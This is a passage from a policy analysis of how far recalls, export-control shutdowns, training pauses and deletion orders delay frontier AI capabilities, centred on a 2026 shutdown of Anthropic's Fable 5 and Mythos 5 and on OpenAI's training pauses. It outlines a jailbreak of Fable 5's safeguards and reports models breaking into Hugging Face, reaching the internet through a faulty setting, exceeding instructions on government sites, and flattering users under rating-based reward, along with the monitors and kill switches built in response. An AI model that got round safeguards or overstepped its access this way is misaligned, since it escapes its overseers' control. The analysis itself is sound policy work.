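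Article 93 doesn't mention substitutes, but a provider could argue that a recall is not "appropriate" if the same capability remains on sale from another provider. The definition of systemic risk is less helpful to that argument. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the Act defines those as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model therefore still meets the definition when a rival equals it. It may no longer meet the definition once the whole field has advanced, even if it is as dangerous as before.

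The Commerce Department's power comes from export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company by letter that it needs a license to export something, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce cited two provisions to Anthropic, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The first is a regulation BIS can use when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS doesn't have to show that those services lack an alternative to the item.

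The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Here substitutes count at an earlier stage, when the government decides which technologies belong in this category. The statute, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, requires it to consider how far other countries have developed a technology and how well controls would limit its spread. In the policy statement that opens the export control law, printed in GovInfo's *Title 50*, Congress also accepted that controls by one country are generally less effective for items "widely available from foreign sources". The policy statement is guidance for officials and doesn't prevent them from acting.

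US export rules contain a test for substitutes, called foreign availability. Under BIS's *Part 768*, a company can ask for a national security control to be removed by showing that an item of comparable quality is available to the country in question, from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Quality includes any attribute relevant to the control's purpose, which comes close to the idea of an adequate substitute. If the Commerce Secretary agrees, the control ends unless the President overrides the finding.

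This test would have been of little use to Anthropic in June, because the Secretary has four months to decide. The comparison also refers to characteristics on the government's control list, which has had no entry for AI models since the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025. And a rival American model such as GPT-5.5 doesn't count as a substitute.

### From launch to shutdown in four days

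Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern.

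Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

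The letter came at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, "until further notice". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

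### Two possible reasons for the order

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The fullest public account came a day later from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. By Sacks's account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

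The other reported reason is access from China. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. The administration had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

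The official documents fit the second reason somewhat better. The regulation that Commerce cited deals with items reaching foreign military intelligence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote of "diversion risks" in a June 26 letter that partly eased the order. The two reasons need separate lag tests. If the jailbreak was the problem, it matters whether other models could find the same flaws. If officials feared that a foreign service would use or copy Mythos 5, GPT-5.5's ability to find a few minor flaws matters little.

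### Whether other models could do the same

On the day of the order, Anthropic's case concerned only the jailbreak. It described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Tests that Anthropic reported on June 30 supported this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report, and eight models, including Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Kimi K2.7 matters most for the replication lag because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so a US order could not have removed it.

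Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models can repeat the comparison. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI were in a position to do so. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the repair, but that judgment is about how hard the model is to misuse and doesn't confirm that rivals matched it.

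Sacks rejected the claim that the jailbreak was minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, Amazon's technique must have opened up more than the tasks Anthropic compared. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Outsiders can't settle this without the report, but the fix that ended the dispute supports Anthropic. It was one new filter aimed at one technique, which would be a small response to a jailbreak that gave the public a cyber weapon.

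### Support and criticism

Some lawyers thought the order was reasonable in principle. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses, such as a leading AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

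Others doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order, because people who use a hosted model never receive its weights. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests the existing rules didn't cover it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

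Another criticism is that export controls don't suit software. The think tank R Street argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers that inspectors can track. That argument is good for published weights but weaker here, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, which is why one letter could end worldwide access in under five hours. But officials lacked a way to separate foreign users from American ones.

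The selective use of the power is harder to defend. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, although Jassy's warning had covered all of them. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order.

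### What the 18 days withheld

| | Finding the flaws in Amazon's report | Mythos 5's stronger hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use them before the order | Anyone with a recent model | Vetted partners, and anyone who fully broke Fable 5's safeguards |
| Substitutes on June 12 | GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and others | Only weaker ones, such as Mythos Preview |
| Longest delay from the order | None | 14 days for the first partners to regain access, 18 or more for others |

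*The first column relies on Anthropic's tests.*

The order did not delay access to the disputed ability, but no other known model matched Mythos 5's stronger abilities. Two months later, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was still far behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. An order issued three days after launch could therefore keep those abilities from some people for as long as it lasted, but most of those people were defenders. Ordinary users of Fable 5 had never had these abilities, because the safeguards blocked them and nobody had reported a jailbreak that unlocked them broadly.

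The order could still have stopped an attacker who was about to find one. If skilled attackers needed six months on average, the chance of success during the 18 days would have been about 9%. Taking the model offline also interrupted the search, which might have delayed a later success by up to 18 days. However, the vetted partners certainly lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so partners that still had Mythos Preview could go back to it, but Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber defenses of US allies.

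The order looks more justified if the government's real concern was China. It stopped everyone from collecting Fable 5's answers for distillation, and it cut off any foreign service that had reached Mythos 5 through a partner. Both effects were brief, and a narrower order would also have cut off foreign services. The government chose such an order on June 26, when it let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the license requirement for everyone else.

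### What people did with the time

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days, but the talks stalled on June 16. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

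The main technical result was the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption to users has continued since the order ended. CAISI tested the new safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls.

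In the letter of June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model. Anthropic had meanwhile promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's public explanation went beyond jailbreaks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying the government had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

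Very little of this counts as safety time. Anthropic could have trained the filter while the model stayed online. There is no public sign that software makers used the interval to fix flaws that Fable 5 might otherwise have exposed, and the defenders best placed to find such flaws had lost their strongest tool. The government gained bargaining power, and early access to future models may prove useful. But the bargaining power came from the threat of a long shutdown and would have been the same if ten rivals had offered equally good models.

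The best defense of the order is that officials couldn't know all this on June 12. They had a warning from a credible company about a three-day-old model with exceptional hacking skills, and only the developer's word that the warning was exaggerated. A brief recall while they checked would have been defensible, but the check should have been quick, because Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 by the evening of the order.

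### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a government review before its public release. On June 2 the White House had issued an executive order for a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to very capable models. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when it announced the model on June 26. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

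TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Unlike a recall, a review before release keeps attackers from using the model while officials deliberate, and no existing customer loses access. Defenders can also get the model first, whereas the order against Mythos 5 began by taking it away from them. With GPT-5.6, defenders could have had a 13-day head start, about as long as the one Z.AI gave its security partners.

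The delay still had drawbacks. In *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI objects that this process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from those who need them, including defenders. The process was also only loosely voluntary, and OpenAI had not expected the government to approve individual customers. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, a White House official disputed that the later release needed any clearance.

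For the first five days, the government restricted both companies' newest models, so most customers could not replace one with the other. After July 1, anyone could use Fable 5 again, while GPT-5.6 was still limited to approved customers. Fable 5 could replace GPT-5.6 for a dangerous task only if its safeguards allowed the task, and they blocked the kind of hacking that worried officials.

Neither a review before release nor a recall works on weights that a developer abroad has already published. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, the lawyer Forrest (2026) makes this point about orders that come after release and expects other developers to match Mythos soon.

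### Recalling a defective model

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update was a different kind of recall because it addressed a fault in the model. The company updated the model behind ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later said the update had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within two days, the company changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

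The fault came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and the company believed the new reward had weakened the others that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and small trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

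The flattery was a defect specific to this model, so the recall's value didn't depend on how soon Google or Anthropic could produce an equally flattering chatbot. Capable rivals might even have made the recall more useful by giving users good alternatives in the meantime. Users also lost little that they valued, because OpenAI had an earlier version ready.

To tell the two kinds of case apart, we can ask whether the danger would remain if everyone who used the model switched to the best available alternative. Most of the danger from the GPT-4o update would have gone, although other chatbots flatter people too. According to Anthropic's evidence, all of the danger from the flaws in Amazon's report would have remained, because the alternatives could also find them. Much of the danger from Mythos 5's stronger abilities would have gone, but only until a rival caught up.

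### When a rival's model should count

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. After the June order, Anthropic proposed a version of this idea in a draft system for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak rates low on the first criterion, "capability gain", if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing. Amazon's technique would rate low on this criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack a jailbreak opens up, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

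Developers have used similar reasoning to reserve the right to relax their own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed this if a rival released a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause that would require the company to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defined a model's risk as unacceptable only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack.

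The argument for such clauses is sound. If attackers can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict filters on a hosted one mostly inconvenience honest users, some of whom will move to the unprotected model. A recall is the most extreme restriction of this kind and has the same drawback.

The objection is that every developer could excuse itself by pointing to another. Suppose two companies sell models that are equally useful to criminals. Withdrawing both would prevent all of the harm, but withdrawing only one would prevent none, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. The same excuse also lets risk build up in small steps. If ten developers in turn each accept 5% more risk than the last, arguing that the increase is slight, the tenth ends up 63% above the starting point.

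OpenAI's clause had conditions meant to prevent this. The company had to rigorously confirm the rival's release, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two companies bound by the last condition can't both justify weaker safeguards by citing each other, since each would have to be stricter than the other. But a company without such a rule can still lead the others to lower their safeguards toward its own level. Each developer also judges its own compliance.

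A government is in a better position because it can act against several companies at once. If the only substitute for a dangerous model is one the government can also restrict, it should restrict both or neither. A substitute is a good reason to drop an order only when the government can't restrict it, as with weights that people have already downloaded or a service run from a country that won't cooperate. The old foreign-availability test works this way. It counts only non-US sources, so one American company's product is no reason to lift controls on another's. A President who keeps a control despite a foreign substitute must negotiate with the source country to end the foreign supply.

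In June, this rule would have given no weight to GPT-5.5, the only rival Anthropic named on the day of the order. Kimi K2.7 would have counted, and would have been enough to defeat an order based on the flaws in Amazon's report. It would not have defeated an order based on Mythos 5's stronger abilities, but the government would have had to state that basis and show that someone dangerous was likely to gain access to those abilities. Officials could make such a comparison in days if they named the task they feared and ran it on the leading closed and open-weight models. If they can't wait that long, they could issue an order that lapses after a week or two unless the comparison supports it.

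## Pauses in training

Unlike a recall, which takes away a model people already have, a pause delays a model nobody has yet, so rivals have no original to replicate. The length of the delay depends instead on how far the pausing developer is ahead of the next one. A developer with a three-month lead can delay the world's most advanced AI by at most about three months on its own, however long it pauses. A pause can also give a developer time to repair its own safeguards, regardless of its lead.

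### What a lead is worth

Suppose one developer leads by L and stops for P. It will reach its next level of ability P later than planned. Its closest rival will reach the same level L after the leader's original date. The frontier moves when the first of them arrives, so:

delay to the frontier = min(L, P)

| Length of the pause | Delay to the frontier | Developer's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
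| Two weeks | Two weeks | About 11 weeks ahead |
| 90 days | 90 days | About level |
| One year | Three months | Nine months behind |

*The developer starts with a three-month lead, and its rival keeps working at the same pace.*

A pause uses up the lead that makes it effective. After a two-week pause, the developer in this example could stop for another 11 weeks before its rival overtook it. After a 90-day pause, it could no longer delay the frontier on its own. A developer in second place can't delay the frontier unless the leader stops too. If A leads B by one month and C by six, A can delay the frontier by one month alone, or by six if B also pauses.

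### How rivals respond

The formula assumes that rivals carry on as before, but those that learn from the leader may slow down when it stops. If a rival works at r times its usual pace during the pause, it needs L/r to catch up. Assuming that it then advances as fast as the leader would have, the formula becomes:

delay to the frontier = min(L/r, P)

In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, which corresponds to r = 0.5. At that pace, a year-long pause by a developer with a three-month lead would delay the frontier by six months instead of three.

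A rival might also speed up by hiring researchers who don't want to sit out the pause, winning over customers and investors, or spending more because it now has a chance to take the lead. If r rises to 1.5, the rival catches up in two months, and a 90-day pause gains as much as a one-year pause.

Anthropic seems to think that rivals can learn a lot from a leader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, citing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so this is weak evidence about the size of r. It does suggest that a developer that pauses and explains why in detail may help its rivals catch up.

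The developer may also make up some of the lost time afterwards, because its researchers keep having ideas and its new chips keep arriving during the pause. OpenAI may be an example. Its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and then improved very quickly. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, using computing power it had accumulated. If so, a pause that stopped only large training runs could end in a similar burst of progress. A 90-day pause would cause 45 days of lasting delay if the developer recovered half of the lost time.

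### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced the first of two pauses on August 18, 2026, after its research model had broken into Hugging Face and early tests had suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, as did many other tasks involving Astra.

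OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work more strongly from the internet and its other systems, and attacked its own research environments to look for weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

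The new monitoring system detected the incident that led to the second pause. On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access through a faulty setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

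The public learned of the pause on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior.

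During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI had built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 also reports.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they could have delayed the frontier by at most that long, and only if OpenAI was in the lead, which it may not have been. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's models had by then "become the frontier". If so, the pauses delayed the frontier by little or nothing.

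The pauses were still useful because the immediate danger came from weak containment at one company, which OpenAI could fix whether or not Anthropic or Google kept training. They were also a better use of time than the 18-day order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since it would have been risky to keep running powerful agents in an environment with a known hole. OpenAI says the work was very costly and caused long delays, though a pause may have been less of a burden than usual for a company so short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones.

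### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

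The lead formula supports this reasoning for capability hazards, because a developer without a lead gains no time for the world by pausing alone. But the formula leaves out how one developer's example can influence others. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices spread because recruits and customers reward them, and that a leading company has the most influence on what others do. If that is right, a firm promise to pause might have encouraged others to make one. A promise that applies only while the company believes it is ahead gives rivals less to rely on.

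### A wait before AI builds AI

In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. But Amodei does want to slow it down, and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster without human control.

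Anthropic has adopted a weaker version. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successor, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Under the lead formula, Anthropic's lead shrinks if it waits alone but not if all its rivals wait too. This may explain why a company would propose a longer wait for everyone than it accepts for itself.

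Such a wait costs less time than a full pause of the same length, because people and older models keep working. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast. During a wait of W days, the company does work that would have taken W/s days with the new model's help, so:

delay from the wait = W × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model speeds up research by a quarter, a 90-day wait delays the company by 18 days. The delay is 45 days if the model doubles the speed of research and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and comes close to a full pause when AI does most of the research.

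But the company has to wait again for every much stronger model. If it introduced two a year and each doubled the speed of research, it would lose 90 days a year to a rival the law didn't cover, so a four-month lead would last 16 months. The rival might gain even more if the new model were on sale during the wait, because the rival could use it for research while the company could not.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This objection has some merit, because a law that slows everyone equally protects whoever is ahead when it starts. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters that the US was leading China by a lot and would not be "putting on brakes". Under the formula, though,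 a large lead would make an American pause possible, because US developers far ahead of the nearest Chinese one could all stop for a while without being overtaken.

### Coordinated pauses and antitrust law

A pause that binds every leading developer can last until someone outside the agreement catches up. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach.

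A joint pause could also be illegal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. A court might not agree, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talks about a pause. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering discussions of safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

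A law requiring every developer to wait would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. Companies could also avoid it by separately adopting the same public limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each developer would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, accepting that they would reveal OpenAI's progress to competitors.

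*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. If companies act separately, their legal risk should be lower, but each is less sure that the others will stop.

A limit on pretraining loss would also miss much of what makes models capable. GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concerns that developers would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, nevertheless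 published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. Comparing loss across companies would be harder, because it depends on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

### Limits on computing power

A government that wanted a longer pause could ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Barnett describes an international version in which states would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory and check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, which would make the pause much less disruptive.

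The limit would weaken as training methods improved. A limit set at a fifth of the computing needed to train a dangerous model today would allow such a model after 18 months if the requirement fell threefold a year, eight months if it fell tenfold, and under five months if it fell 60-fold. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks that a pause of more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research too.

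Developers could also spread one large training run over many permitted sites. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored sites or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, but a skilled developer might hide that traffic. And a model that improves when given more computing time could become dangerous after training without breaking the limit.

Restrictions on research would be harder to enforce than restrictions on chips. Inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. This could work because few people can advance frontier AI, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret program unnoticed. But some researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and restrictions on people would be much less effective if AI systems did the research themselves.

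Verification is also a political problem. Each government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips or secret research program, including at military sites it doesn't want foreigners to see. Barnett points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which allowed intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. However, establishing what a chip is computing is harder than counting missiles. If governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and lose the benefits of existing models too.

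Barnett works at MIRI, which supports an international halt, and says that leaders are unlikely to accept such checks today. Barnett instead recommends preparations that cost less, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. These would also help a government enforce a short pause. Barnett wants the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, partly because nobody can yet prove to another state that every copy of a trained model has been deleted.

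A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken as training methods improve, as a computing limit does, because it would still cover a model that used less computing to predict text equally well. But a developer that wanted to cheat would find it much easier to hide its model's loss than 10,000 chips, because only the developer can measure the loss, while an inspector can see a large data center from outside.

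### What a month is worth when progress speeds up

The formulas so far measure a lead in months, but how much models improve in a month can change. OpenAI's loss data cover 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, including one unreleased model, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. On this measure, a three-month lead now covers as much improvement as 21 months did before.

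According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), however, two indexes of what finished models can do show no matching jump. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the jump may come from how OpenAI measured it, but expresses doubt about this. An earlier acceleration is better established. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. On that measure, a three-month lead now represents as much progress as nearly six months did before.

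AI-assisted research could lengthen the replication lag if only the leader has the best assistant. A follower that advanced half as fast would need six months to cover three months of the leader's progress, so the leader could pause for longer without losing its lead. But followers can buy or download capable assistants too, and they can adopt a new method later and catch up. In nostalgebraist's reading of the data, OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025 and Anthropic then caught up. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. The effect on the lag will depend on how quickly those methods spread.

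Faster progress also makes each month of a pause more valuable, because it delays a larger gain in ability. But safety work may not speed up as much. Suppose a company needs 60 days to prepare safeguards for each new generation of models and can't train the next one in the meantime. It must stop training for about a sixth of the time if a new generation arrives once a year, and for a third if one arrives every six months. A company with a three-month lead could pause once without being overtaken, but before pausing again it would need its rivals to stop too.

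## Deleting models and withdrawing published weights

A deletion order is meant to undo a training run that a pause would have prevented. Even if every copy is deleted, the developer can train the model again and rivals can finish their own, so the capability is unavailable only until one of them succeeds. If the weights are already public, an order can make the model harder to find but can't eliminate it.

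### Retraining time

Retraining time (R) is how long a developer needs to rebuild a deleted model from the data, code and knowledge it still has. If L of the replication lag remains and the order also bans retraining for a period B, then:

delay from deletion = min(L, B + R)

Suppose a developer needs three months to retrain a deleted model, and its nearest rival needs six months to build an equivalent. Deletion alone gains only three months, because the developer then has the model back. Banning retraining for the first three months raises the gain to six. A longer ban gains nothing more if the rival takes exactly six months, but it helps if six months is only an average, since the rival may take longer.

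| Ban on retraining | Developer has the model back after | Delay if the rival needs exactly 6 months | Expected delay if the rival needs 6 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |

*The last column assumes that the rival's chance of finishing is the same each day.*

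A recall can therefore gain more time than deletion. In this example, a six-month recall gains all six months, twice as much as deletion without a ban. But deletion prevents anyone from stealing the weights or quietly switching the model back on in the meantime.

Retraining usually costs less than the original project because the engineers already know which experiments failed. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run accounted for about a quarter of the project's total cost, and repeating such a run can take about a month.

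Retraining costs even less if the developer can keep a related model. If an order required DeepSeek to delete R1 but not its base model, the company could rebuild R1 for only about 5% of the combined cost of training both. To prevent this, an order has to cover copies saved during training, adapted versions and any model trained on the deleted model's answers.

### The FTC's orders to destroy models

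The best-known deletion orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Lawyers call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement" because it makes a company give up what it gained by misusing data. The FTC issues these orders because of how a company got its data, not to keep a dangerous capability away from anyone.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users to profile voters. In November 2019 the FTC's *Final Order* required it to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived even partly from it, within ten days of the order taking effect. The company also had to name everyone it had shared the data with. But it had already gone bankrupt, and The Next Web (2019) concluded that the decision meant little by then. The separate settlements with two individuals, Nix and Kogan, may have mattered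 more. According to the FTC opinion, they also had to destroy the data and the algorithms, and unlike the company, they could have kept using them.

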